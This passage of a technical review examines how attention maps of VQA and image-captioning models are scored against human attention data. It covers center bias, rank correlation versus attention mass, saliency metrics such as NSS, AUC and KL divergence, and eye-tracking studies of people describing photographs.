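This check replaces a bias toward the center with a bias away from it. In a neutral sample, human maps that lean toward the center would balance those that lean away. The reduced set includes only maps that lean away or show no preference, so anything that resembles the center map should do badly on it. The saliency model resembles the center map very closely, so its negative score is weak evidence of whether it can find the right things in a picture.

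Saliency research has a similar problem with shuffled AUC, which measures how well a model distinguishes the places people fixated in one picture from those they fixated in others. Most of those other places are near the center, so predicting the center does little to raise the score. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that the score can favor "anti-center" predictions, which put too much weight on the edges.

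A partial correlation would have been a fairer control. It estimates how well two maps agree after removing what each shares with a third, here the center map, and it keeps all the data. The averages that Das and colleagues report are enough for a rough calculation for the saliency model:

(0.497 − 0.877 × 0.458) / √((1 − 0.877²)(1 − 0.458²)) = 0.22

So the saliency model probably matches people on more than the center of the image. Calculating picture by picture could give a somewhat different figure, but one near −0.063 is unlikely.

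The same calculation for HieCoAtt requires its correlation with the center map, which Das and colleagues do not report. If that correlation is 0, HieCoAtt's partial correlation with people is 0.30, higher than the saliency model's. If the correlation with the center map is 0.15, the two models' partial correlations are equal, and if it is 0.30, HieCoAtt's falls to 0.15, below the saliency model's. The conclusion that VQA attention is closer to human attention than the saliency model is therefore depends on HieCoAtt's unreported correlation with the center map.

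The reduced set is also small. Das and colleagues do not say how many maps it contains, but its standard errors are two to three times as large as those on the full set. If the scores were about as spread out as before, only a tenth to a fifth of the maps remained. Das and colleagues describe the relative trends among the VQA models as similar on both sets, but only first place is the same. HieCoAtt's map for words moves from last to second, and SAN-2 falls to last. Given the standard errors, the lower three scores are too close to rank.

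The 0.114 is still about nine standard errors above zero, so HieCoAtt attends to some of the off-center regions that people sharpen. That doesn't show that the question guided its attention, because a conspicuous object near the edge could attract both the model's attention and people's. A better test would use two questions about the same picture and check whether the model's map for each question matches the human map for that question better than it matches the human map for the other. Center bias and conspicuous objects would affect both comparisons equally.

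Such a test would need questions that make people look at different parts of the same picture. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) recorded the gaze of 20 people answering questions about photographs and found that gaze maps for two different questions about the same picture correlated at 0.709 on average. Much of where people look depends on the picture rather than the question, which helps explain how a model that never receives the question can score so well.

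### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues raise a deeper problem with treating any human map as the right answer. If the region around a cat is sufficient to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then so is every larger region that contains it, up to the whole picture. A map that covers the whole picture would therefore be sufficient for every question. Researchers would like to find the smallest sufficient region, in which every part is necessary.

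However, that region is hard to define in pixels. People would still recognize the cat if random pixels all over it were blacked out, and they would recognize it with a different set missing, so no particular pixel is necessary. Das and colleagues leave open what units would make the question meaningful. Objects or their parts are an obvious candidate, but a cat's head and its tail may each be sufficient alone, so neither would be necessary.

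A model can therefore score low even when it attends to good evidence. Suppose the question is "Is it raining?" and the picture shows umbrellas on one side and wet pavement on the other. A worker who has to sharpen as little as possible will choose one of them. If the model attends to the other, most of its highest-ranked cells will be blank in the worker's map. Averaging several people's maps would help if different people chose different evidence, but the training pairs have too few maps for that, since only the validation set has three per pair.

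The maps can also omit information that workers used. If a worker can tell from the blurred picture that the scene is a beach, they can answer "Where is this?" without sharpening anything.

### Is unblurring the same as attention?

Chen and colleagues object that the maps "may not accurately reflect the actual attention of the task performers", because the workers marked the pictures after the fact. The choice of interface strengthens this objection. Das and colleagues rejected a version in which workers did not know the answer, because its maps were incomplete. Those workers were doing what a VQA model does, including looking in the wrong places and giving up too soon. In the version Das and colleagues kept, workers already knew the answer and were preparing a picture for someone else. The resulting maps are closer to annotated regions than to records of someone working out an answer. Workers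 still had to search the blurred image, though, and some of the strokes they made while searching remain in the maps. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* counts such strokes as noise.

Chen and colleagues cite the comparison of mouse and eye tracking by Tavakoli and colleagues as evidence. But the people in that study viewed pictures freely, with no question to answer, so it is only indirect evidence about VQA-HAT.

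Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) test this more directly in *VQA-MHUG*. They tracked the eyes of 49 people answering questions about pictures from the VQA dataset, then compared the gaze maps with other human attention maps for the pictures the collections shared. One of the other collections, SALICON, comes from people who moved a mouse freely over a blurred picture without being asked a question.

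| Human attention maps | Rank correlation with gaze in VQA-MHUG | Rank correlation with the center |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants in VQA-MHUG (gaze) | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| Chen and colleagues (gaze) | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON (mouse, no question) | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT (unblurring) | 0.612 | 0.339 |

Gaze agrees less with unblurring than with gaze recorded in another laboratory, which supports Chen and colleagues. It even agrees slightly less with unblurring than with mouse tracking done without a question, though the two comparisons use different pictures.

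Some of the shortfall has causes other than workers attending to the wrong things. Gaze and the SALICON maps both lean toward the center, which raises their agreement whatever the picture shows. VQA-HAT leans toward the center less. Its blank cells are also tied with one another, which limits how well it can correlate with a gaze map, since blurring leaves the gaze map with few ties. Some of the difference may even count in VQA-HAT's favor as a record of relevant regions, because people's eyes often start near the middle of a picture before they have found anything useful.

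Sood and colleagues ran a check similar to Das and colleagues'. They masked 300 pictures so that only the parts people had looked at remained visible. Two new participants answered 62.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9 percent for people who saw the full pictures. So the gaze maps and the unblurring maps both preserve nearly everything people need to answer, yet they correlate at only 0.612. A model could also attend to everything needed to answer and still score well below 1 against either kind of map.

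## How attention mass and rank correlation can disagree

Attention correctness, or attention mass, measures how much weight a map puts in a region and ignores how the map distributes the rest. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the cells by weight, so the two measures can rank the same two maps differently, one placing first the map that the other places second. In a nine-cell example of this, the region is the first two cells, which hold 70 percent of the human weight.

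| Cell (and human rank) | Human | Map A | Map B | Rank in B | Squared difference in rank, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.1151 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.1141 | 0.400 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.1131 | 0.002 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.1121 | 0.005 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.1111 | 0.008 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.1101 | 0.012 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.1091 | 0.018 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.1081 | 0.025 | 4 | 16 |
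| 9 | 0.005 | 0.1071 | 0.030 | 3 | 36 |

Map A has the same order as the human map but is almost flat. Its attention correctness is 0.1151 + 0.1141 = 0.23, barely above the uniform baseline of 2/9, or 0.22. Map B puts 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 of its weight in the region.

Every cell in A has the right rank, so A's rank correlation is 1. In B, the first two cells have the right ranks and the other seven are in reverse order. B's squared rank differences add up to 112, so its correlation is 1 − (6 × 112)/(9 × 80) = 0.07. Those seven cells hold only 10 percent of B's weight, but rank correlation counts an error among the least attended cells as heavily as one among the most attended.

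The effect is larger on the usual grid of 196 cells. A map that ranks the ten most attended cells exactly as humans do, but puts the other 186 in random order, has a rank correlation of 0.15 on average. A map that ranks those ten cells last but has the other 186 in the right order scores 0.71. Real maps are smoother, so such extreme cases are unlikely. But the low end of a gaze map contains little information about attention, because nobody looked at most of those cells. Their order comes largely from the tails of the blur, which give more weight to cells closer to a fixation.

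*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports a real case of disagreement. It compares the VQA-HAT maps with the attention of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model, averaged over layers and over the words of each answer. The model's attention at the 5 percent of places that people had sharpened most was about half a standard deviation above its average for the picture (an NSS of 0.485). Yet the rank correlation over the whole picture was 0.015, which is almost zero. The blank areas in VQA-HAT probably lower that figure, but they can't explain all of it, because another method of extracting a map from the same model reached 0.250 against the same human maps.

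### Temperature and sharpness

Map A can reach a high attention correctness without changing the order of its weights. Raising each weight to the 10th power and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the score from 0.23 to 0.30. With the 100th power, the first two weights become 0.585 and 0.244, and the score is 0.83. The rank correlation stays at 1 because the order stays the same.

This operation is the same as changing the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores *e*ᵢ before the exponential. Raising the weights to the 100th power is equivalent to setting the temperature to 0.01. Das and colleagues chose rank correlation partly so that the temperature would not affect their comparison.

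Rank correlation makes sense if the question is how a model ranks regions by attention. Two models may rank the regions identically and differ only in how far apart their weights are. The ranking in a nearly flat map may still matter, because later layers can amplify small differences.

But changing the temperature of a trained model would probably change its output, because the attention weights determine what the next layer receives. With map A, the model passes on nearly the plain average of all nine cells, and only 23 percent of that average comes from the region. With the sharpened version, 83 percent does. Sharpness therefore matters when the question is whether the model selected the dog rather than slightly preferred it.

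Christian and colleagues measured sharpness separately, using entropy. They converted it into an effective number of cells, which is 196 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with all its weight in one cell. Human gaze covered the equivalent of about 18 cells when people reported someone else's attention and 26 when they described the scene. The LSTM captioning models spread their attention over about 195 cells, and the transformers over 91 to 148. The LSTM models still had higher rank correlations with gaze than the transformers, and they also led on five other scores.

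A map this flat can have high attention correctness only if the region is large. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far a map with a given entropy can depart from uniform. For the LSTM models, it implies that no region could hold, on average, more than about 0.05 of attention mass above its uniform baseline. Some of this flatness comes from averaging the maps over all the words in a caption, so the map for a single word may be sharper.

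### Applying attention mass to gaze

Attention correctness is measured over a region, but a gaze map has no outline. One solution is to set a threshold and treat the cells with gaze above it as the region. The table shows how the scores of three maps change as the threshold falls and the region grows.

| Cells in the region | Uniform baseline | Map A | A, sharpened | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
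| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Every score rises as the region grows, but the highest-scoring map changes. The sharpened version of A scores highest when the region has one cell, B when it has two, and A again when it has three or more.

Researchers use different thresholds. Shen kept the top 5 percent of the human map when computing NSS, as did Christian and colleagues, and Bylinskii and colleagues mention studies that kept 20 percent. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), a study of how people judge saliency maps, set the threshold for each model's map halfway between its lowest and highest values, and cites earlier work that set it one standard deviation above the mean. Either rule would select the first two cells of the human map in the example. The study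 warns that the threshold can be critical for a score's value but suggests that it matters less for the ranking of cases. In the nine-cell example, the threshold changes the ranking too. *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* calls the choice of percentile in one measure of this kind "completely arbitrary".

Unlike boxes, a region that covers a fixed share of the picture gives every picture the same uniform baseline. With a 5 percent threshold, the baseline is always 0.05, so large subjects don't raise the score. But the region is then the same size whether people looked at one face or six.

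Thresholding also discards how much people looked at each cell. The human map puts only 0.70 of its weight in the two-cell region, so map B scores higher than the map that defined the region. A model can therefore outscore the human map just by concentrating its attention more than people do.

The other solution is to keep the whole gaze map, multiply it by the model's attention map cell by cell, and add up the products. Map A scores 0.114, the sharpened version 0.321 and map B 0.322, while a uniform map scores 0.111. This needs no threshold, and errors in the cells that people ignored hardly affect the score.

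However, this score favors concentration even more strongly. The human map scores only 0.269 against itself, while a map that puts all its weight on the first cell gets the highest possible score, 0.40, even though 60 percent of human attention went elsewhere. A model trained to maximize this score would learn to put all its attention on a single point.

### Scores borrowed from saliency research

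NSS avoids that problem because it rescales the model's map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the fixations follow a known distribution, the expected NSS is the sum of the rescaled weights, each multiplied by the share of gaze in its cell. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, prove that the gaze distribution itself has the highest expected NSS. In the example, the human map scores 1.19 against its own distribution, and the map with all its weight on the first cell scores 0.92.

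Studies of model attention borrow five other scores from the same field.

- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives more weight to a randomly chosen fixated place than to a randomly chosen unfixated one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. The curve plots the share of fixations that a map captures against the share of unfixated area that it captures, as the threshold on the map falls.
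- **Shuffled AUC** makes the same comparison, but draws the second place from people's fixations in other pictures.
- **Pearson correlation** (CC) rescales both maps as NSS does, multiplies them cell by cell and averages the products. It runs from −1 to 1.
- **Histogram intersection** (SIM) takes the smaller of the two weights in each cell and adds them up.
- **KL divergence** is Σ *g*ᵢ log(*g*ᵢ/αᵢ), where *g* is the gaze map scaled to sum to 1. It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit, so lower is better.

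The next table applies these metrics to the example, except for shuffled AUC, which needs other pictures. For NSS and AUC, the first two cells count as fixated, with equal weight.

| Score | Map A | A, sharpened | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention correctness | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NSS | 1.36 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
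| Histogram intersection | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Only rank correlation ranks A above B. AUC gives all three maps the same score, because in each of them both fixated cells rank above all the others. Histogram intersection and KL divergence give the best score to the sharpened version of A, which resembles the human map both inside and outside the region.

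Map A scores surprisingly well on Pearson correlation for an almost uniform map, because rescaling stretches its tiny differences until they are as large as those in any other map. For example, a map made of 99 percent uniform attention and 1 percent human attention has a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 with the human map and the same NSS as the human map, but its attention correctness is only 0.227. So although NSS and Pearson correlation use the actual weights, they don't show that a map is close to uniform. Other changes in sharpness, such as raising the weights to a power, do affect them.

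### What each score responds to

Bylinskii and colleagues tested how these scores (except rank correlation) behave on 300 photographs. In one experiment, they set randomly chosen above-average pixels in the human map to zero and scored the result against the original. They expressed each loss as a share of the distance between the human limit and chance. With a quarter of the above-average pixels gone, Pearson correlation lost 15 percent, AUC 17 percent, NSS 19 percent and histogram intersection 33 percent. KL divergence lost 122 percent, so a map that kept three quarters of those pixels scored worse than a uniform map.

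KL divergence reacts so strongly because it divides by the model's weight. If that weight is zero anywhere people looked, the result is infinite, so programs add a tiny constant. In the nine-cell example, if the sharpened version of A had exactly zero in the last cell instead of 0.0004, its KL divergence would rise from 0.18 to 0.32 with the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use. That cell holds half a percent of human attention. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding or cropping a map can.

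The baselines of Bylinskii and colleagues also show the effect of center bias. Their center prior scores 0.78 on AUC, almost as high as one viewer's gaze (0.80), but only 0.51 on shuffled AUC. Chance is therefore a weak baseline for AUC. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.81 for GPT-4o's risk heat maps and notes that this is substantially above chance (0.5). The center prior scored only 0.03 lower, although on different pictures with different viewers.

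The table combines their findings with the calculations above.

| Score | Sharpness | Size of the region | Order outside the region | Center bias | Zeros in the model's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention correctness | Rises as weight moves into the region | Uniform map scores the region's share of the area | No effect | Favors central maps if regions are central | No effect outside the region |
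| Rank correlation | No effect | Uses no region | Large effect | Favors central maps | Matter only as ties |
| AUC | No effect | Chance stays at 0.5 | No effect | Favors central maps | Count as low values |
| Shuffled AUC | No effect | Chance stays at 0.5 | Small effect | Works against central maps | Count as low values |
| NSS | Partial: cannot detect added uniform weight | Highest possible score falls as the region grows | Small effect | Favors central maps | Count as low values |
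| Pearson correlation | Partial, as for NSS | Uses no region | Small effect | Favors central maps | Count as low values |
| Histogram intersection | Best when it matches the human map | Uses no region | Small effect | Favors central maps | Lower the overlap |
| KL divergence | Best when it matches the human map | Uses no region | Matters where the model's weight is very small | Favors central maps | Very large penalty |

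The highest possible NSS falls as the fixated region grows. If the fixated places cover a share *p* of the picture, the limit is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). For two cells out of nine, the limit is 1.87, so map B's 1.85 is nearly perfect. For the top 5 percent of a picture, the limit is 4.36, so an NSS of 1.85 would be less than half of what is possible.

In practice, the scores often agree about which saliency models are best. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on a public benchmark by each score. The rankings by NSS, Pearson correlation, AUC, histogram intersection and earth mover's distance were similar, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. Earth mover's distance measures how far weight would have to move to turn one map into the other, so it penalizes near misses less than the other scores do. KL divergence and shuffled AUC gave different rankings. The scores agree more closely once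 developers have tuned their models' center bias, blur and scale, so much of the disagreement comes from those properties. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or Pearson correlation for general use.

### Why one map cannot win on every score

The disagreement would remain even with better data. Kümmerer and colleagues invented a distribution of fixations, so they knew the right answer exactly, and worked out which map should do best on each score. For NSS it was the distribution itself. For Pearson correlation and KL divergence it was a blurred version, because those scores compare a model with a blurred gaze map. For shuffled AUC it was the distribution divided by the center bias. They then drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations and scored all the maps. Each map did best on the scores it was designed for and was beaten on others, although all the maps were derived from the same true distribution.

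Their solution is to have a saliency model predict a probability for each place, and then derive a separate map for each score from these probabilities. When they did this for six models on 1,003 photographs, all the scores ranked the models in the same order. With the models' original maps, the rankings had been inconsistent.

This solution is hard to apply to attention. Developers of a saliency model can reshape its output to suit a score because that output is a prediction of gaze. An attention map is a step in the model's computation, so blurring it or dividing it by the center bias produces weights the model never used. Those weights may be acceptable for testing whether gaze could be predicted from the model's attention, but not for determining how the model distributed its attention. To determine that, researchers have to choose a score that measures the property they care about.

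### Liu and colleagues' comparison of scores

Liu and colleagues compared attention correctness with three measures of distance: L1 (the sum of the absolute differences), L2 (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) and KL divergence. For each noun phrase in the forced captions, they used these distances to compare the implicit model's map with the target map, which spreads its weight evenly over the box. Spearman's correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of the four measures, and they concluded that attention correctness agrees with the others and is the most intuitive.

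The agreement with L1 is close to an algebraic identity. If the box covers *n* cells, the target gives each of them 1/*n*. As long as the model gives none of them more than that, the weight missing inside the box equals the excess weight outside it, and

L1 = 2 × (1 − attention correctness)

In Liu and colleagues' illustration, all four cells in the box have weights below the target of 0.25, so the score of 0.54 corresponds to an L1 distance of 0.92. Similarly, if the model spreads the weight inside the box evenly, the KL divergence from the target is −log(attention correctness), regardless of how the weight outside the box is distributed.

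Variation in region size also makes the measures agree. If a model attends equally everywhere, then for a box covering a share *p* of the picture, its attention correctness is *p*, its L1 distance is 2(1 − *p*) and its KL divergence is −log *p*. Its L2 distance also falls steadily as the box grows. All four measures therefore rank the phrases in the same order, from the smallest box to the largest, and every correlation is 1. The real model's maps were not uniform, but its scores depended heavily on box size, so a correlation of 0.96 across phrases with boxes of every size is weak evidence that the measures agree about attention. Repeating the comparison among phrases with boxes of similar size would be a better test.

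The measures can disagree completely when the region stays the same. One example uses the earlier two-cell region, with a target of 0.5 in each cell, and compares a uniform map with one that has all its weight on the first cell.

| Score | Uniform map | All weight on the first cell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention correctness | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| L1 distance | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| L2 distance | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence from the target | 1.50 | infinite |

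The concentrated map scores better on attention correctness and L1, while the uniform one scores better on L2 and KL divergence. The high correlations on Flickr30k therefore depend on the maps and boxes that Liu and colleagues had, and might not hold for a model with much sharper attention.

Liu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare lists of scores, but did not test it for comparing two maps. Using it that way would not have revealed the conflict between maps A and B, because a box has only two levels, inside and outside. If tied cells share their average rank, A and B both have a rank correlation of 0.72 with the two-cell box, the highest possible for a map without ties. The order of the other seven cells affects the correlation only when a graded human map, such as a gaze map, replaces the box.

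## Eye tracking of people describing pictures

Researchers compare captioning models with people by tracking people's eyes while they describe pictures aloud. He et al. (2019) did this because papers on captioning models often presented attention maps as "mimicking human attention", and nobody had checked that claim against recordings of people writing or speaking captions. Christian et al. (2026) made a similar comparison using four models that they trained for the purpose.

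### Recording gaze and speech together

He and colleagues recorded two collections. For capgaze1, five people each described the same 1,000 photographs. For capgaze2, eleven people described 3,000 photographs from COCO, with three people per photograph. Each session of 20 photographs began with a red cross in the middle of the screen for two seconds, followed by the first photograph. The person described it aloud in one sentence, then pressed a button for the next one. People often scanned the picture silently before they spoke, and they took 6.79 seconds on average.

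The photographs in capgaze1 come from Pascal-50S, which has 50 written captions per picture. Yun, Peng and colleagues (2013), in *Studying Relationships Between Human Gaze, Description, and Computer Vision*, had already tracked three people looking at the same photographs for three seconds each, with no task. A separate group described the photographs. This collection, which He and colleagues call sbugaze, let them compare describing with free viewing. Talking while being tracked did not seem to make the descriptions worse. The capgaze1 descriptions scored 0.937 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches many human ones, and the sbugaze descriptions scored 0.938.

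Two other collections have fewer pictures but more people per picture. *DIDEC* (Van Miltenburg, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) recorded Dutch students, and *SNAG* (Vaidyanathan, Prud’hommeaux and colleagues, 2018) recorded American students.

| Collection | Photographs | People tracked | Recordings | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sbugaze | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | View freely for 3 seconds |
| SNAG | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | Say what is happening (about 22 seconds) |
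| DIDEC | 307 | 45 | 4,604 | Describe in Dutch, with no time limit |
| capgaze1 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | Describe in one sentence |
| capgaze2 | 3,000 | 11 | 9,000 | Describe in one sentence |

The capgaze collections are the largest, but their gaze maps are rough because only three to five people viewed each picture. *Describing Images Fast and Slow* (2024), which studies how much people's gaze and speech vary, used DIDEC instead, partly because He and colleagues kept only one gaze point in four and because people had checked only a small part of SNAG's automatic transcripts.

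DIDEC also includes gaze data from 48 other people who viewed the same pictures freely for three seconds. Van Miltenburg and colleagues made a gaze map for each person and compared the maps in pairs. For 300 of the 307 pictures, the describers' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the free viewers' maps. The free viewers' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the describers' maps for only 116 pictures. The researchers conclude that describing a picture makes people's gaze more coherent. However, the describers could look for as long as they liked, and a map built from more fixations is less noisy, so viewing time may explain part of the difference.

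He and colleagues controlled for time by analyzing the first three seconds of each description separately. They left out one person at a time and measured how well the others' fixations predicted that person's. The AUC was 0.84 among describers and 0.81 among free viewers. The comparison is uneven because capgaze1 has five people per picture and sbugaze only three, and fixations from more people give a better prediction.

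### Why there is no human map for each word

A captioning model produces an attention map for every word, so a human map for every word would be useful too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried the obvious method on SNAG, linking each word to whatever the speaker was looking at when they said it. They compared the results with links that an annotator had drawn between words and regions. Only 42 percent of the links the method produced were correct, and it found only 30 percent of the annotator's links. Assuming that people name a thing one second after looking at it barely helped (43 and 31 percent). A program that learned which words and regions tend to occur together found 50 percent of the annotator's links, but only 43 percent of the links it produced were correct.

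An example from DIDEC shows one reason for the mismatch. A speaker began by saying that a group of people was eating, then noticed the menu on the table and corrected herself to say that they were about to order. She had started speaking before she finished looking, so during her first words she was partly looking for what to say later.

Both He et al. and Christian et al. avoid the problem by pooling gaze over the whole description and averaging the model's maps over all the words of its caption. The comparison therefore ignores which word goes with which place. A model that attends to the cat when it writes "dog" and to the dog when it writes "cat" gets the same average map as a model that matches them correctly, although attention correctness would distinguish the two.

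### The attention ratio

To measure how much people look at the things they describe, He and colleagues use the attention ratio:

attention ratio = fixations on a region / all fixations on the picture

This ratio is the human counterpart of attention correctness, because if every fixation gets an equal weight and the weights sum to 1, the ratio is the total weight inside the region. *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models* (Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same formula on the free-viewing gaze data in sbugaze.

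| Where the fixations fell | Free viewing | Describing, first 3 seconds | Describing, whole time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the description | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Other objects | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Background in the description | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Other background | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

People describing a picture put 63 percent of their fixations on the objects they mention. A model with an attention correctness near 1 would be much more selective than a person. People look at the main objects early and then look slightly more at the background, such as a wall or the sky.

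The 0.63 for people isn't comparable to the 0.52 that Liu and colleagues found for their implicit model, because the human figure covers all the described objects together, while the model's covers one phrase at a time. The uniform baseline is also unknown, because He and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the described objects fill. People achieve 0.47 of the possible gain over uniform attention if the objects fill 30 percent of the picture, and 0.38 if they fill 40 percent.

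The ratio for single objects is lower. The object that people named first received 49 percent of fixations, while 20 percent went to the second and 15 percent to the third. The shares were almost the same in free viewing (50, 20 and 16 percent), so the order of mention probably reflects prominence in the picture more than the work of composing a sentence.

He and colleagues also found that describers fixated 96 percent of the objects they mentioned, but mentioned only 44 percent of the objects they fixated. They spent 1.68 seconds looking at a described object and 0.52 seconds looking at an undescribed one. Attention correctness penalizes a model for giving some weight to things it never mentions, even though people also look at things they don't mention.

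These percentages depend on what counts as an object. For free viewing, He and colleagues report that people fixated 87 percent of described objects, while Tavakoli and colleagues found 60 percent with the same photographs and gaze data. Tavakoli and colleagues attribute a similar gap between their figure and earlier work to their longer list of categories (222 instead of 20) and to treating background as objects. An attention ratio would also change with the list, because relabeling a region reassigns the fixations on it.

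### Soft attention and SalGAN

He et al. tested the soft attention model of Xu et al. against SalGAN, a deep network trained to predict where people look in free viewing. SalGAN receives no caption and produces one map per picture.

| | NSS, free viewing | NSS, describing | Shuffled AUC, free viewing | Shuffled AUC, describing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalGAN | 1.929 | 1.618 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| Soft attention | 1.149 | 1.128 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

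SalGAN predicts where people look while describing pictures better than a captioning model's attention does. Center bias can't explain the whole lead, because SalGAN also scores higher on shuffled AUC, which penalizes maps that favor the center.

The result is less surprising given that SalGAN trained on human gaze, whereas soft attention trained only on captions, which rewarded matching gaze only if that helped to predict words. The comparison shows that learning to write captions is not enough to make a model's attention match human gaze better than a good saliency model does. Soft attention's NSS is still well above chance, but He and colleagues did not score a center prior, so it is unclear how far above one it is. The center prior tested by Bylinskii and colleagues had an NSS of 0.92, on other pictures.

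He and colleagues also compared the order of human and model attention. They cut each person's gaze into half-second pieces, made a map for each piece, and matched the sequence to the model's word-by-word maps with dynamic time warping, a method that stretches two sequences to fit each other as well as possible. They measured the distance between matched maps as 1 minus their histogram intersection, so 1 means no overlap. The distance averaged 0.8, and they conclude that human and model attention differ significantly over time.

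Much of that distance may come from how concentrated the gaze is. Half a second of gaze contains only one or two fixations. If they cover 5 percent of the picture evenly, a uniform map overlaps the gaze map by 0.05 and is at a distance of 0.95 from it, wherever the person looked. The gaze maps of two people describing the same picture might also be far apart on this measure, but He and colleagues do not report that distance.

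The image encoder does not seem to be the problem. He and colleagues checked whether any of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer responded strongly (an NSS above 4) to the regions people looked at most. At least one channel did for 78 percent of these regions, which suggests that the attention mechanism receives the information it would need to pick them out. With 512 channels, though, some matches will occur by chance, and a test on randomly placed regions would show how many.

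### Does human-like attention go with better captions?

For each picture, He and colleagues compared the NSS of the model's attention with the CIDEr score of its caption. The rank correlation was 0.01, and it was −0.05 when they compared the match in timing with CIDEr instead. They conclude that similarity to human attention is unrelated to caption quality. Liu and colleagues had found better captions where attention correctness was higher, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

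| | Liu and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Box around the thing a phrase names | Fixations over the whole description |
| Model's map | One per word, taking the best word in a phrase | Average over all words |
| Score | Attention mass in the box | NSS |
| Pictures | Those where the model's caption shares a phrase with a human one | No such selection |
| Caption quality | BLEU-4 for each third of the pictures | CIDEr for each picture |
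| Analysis | High, middle and low groups | Rank correlation across pictures |

Several of these differences could explain why one study found a positive result and the other did not. Attention correctness rises with the size of the box, and pictures with one large subject may be easier to caption. NSS does not rise with box size in this way. Averaging over words also removes information about whether the model attends to the right thing at the right word, which is the property most likely to matter for a caption.

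The analyses also differ in sensitivity. Scores for single captions vary a great deal, so a real difference between groups can correspond to a tiny correlation across pictures. If single-caption scores had a standard deviation of 20 BLEU points, the 2.7-point difference between Liu and colleagues' high and low groups would correspond to a correlation of about 0.06. With 1,000 pictures, a measured correlation of 0.01 is compatible with true values from about −0.05 to 0.07. On that assumption, the two studies' results are compatible, and both indicate that any link is weak. The link Liu and colleagues found may come from box size anyway.

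Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion by comparing models instead of pictures. They built a map from each caption, not from attention weights, by highlighting the objects it mentioned, with more weight on those it mentioned earlier. They then scored the map against free-viewing gaze. Among four captioning models, the two with the best captions also agreed best with gaze, and the researchers conclude that better models agree better with gaze. But the AUC scores run only from 0.664 to 0.671, and the two weaker models rank in the opposite order on CIDEr. The result concerns what the captions mention, so a model with no attention mechanism could score well by naming prominent things.

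A more direct test is to give a model human gaze and see whether its captions improve. Sugano and Bulling (2016), in *Seeing with Humans*, added gaze maps (made by mouse tracking) to the soft attention model. In one version, the model computed attention scores only from the places people had looked at, and CIDEr fell from 0.626 to 0.613. In another, the model learned separate weights for places people had and hadn't looked at, and CIDEr rose to 0.638. The model became better at finding small objects such as kites and knives, but worse at words like "runway" and "fireplace". Sugano and Bulling had found that a network needs more than the fixated regions to recognize what kind of scene a picture shows. A person can recognize an airport without looking straight at the runway, so gaze maps leave out some of the information a captioning model needs.

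He and colleagues also built a model that attends only to regions around predicted fixations. It scored 0.907 CIDEr on COCO, compared with 0.810 for soft attention. Training the gaze predictor on free viewing instead of capgaze2 gave 0.889, so most of the gain did not depend on gaze from people describing pictures. Some of the gain may not depend on gaze at all, because the new model also processes each region separately at a learned size and shape. Testing a version with randomly placed regions would separate the effect of gaze from the effect of this processing.

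### Four captioning models and 49 viewers

Christian and colleagues wanted to know which part of a captioning model determines how closely its attention matches human gaze. They paired each of two encoders with each of two decoders, making four models. The encoder turns the picture into 196 sets of numbers, and the decoder attends to those numbers while writing the caption. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), in which patches of the picture exchange information through attention. The decoders were an LSTM and a transformer. All four models trained on the same roughly 414,000 captions with the same settings.

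Each of the 200 test photographs contained at least one person. Of the 49 viewers, 22 described the scene. The other 27 chose someone in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. Christian and colleagues call this the social task, and they trained the models further for it on 3,299 captions from 17 other people.

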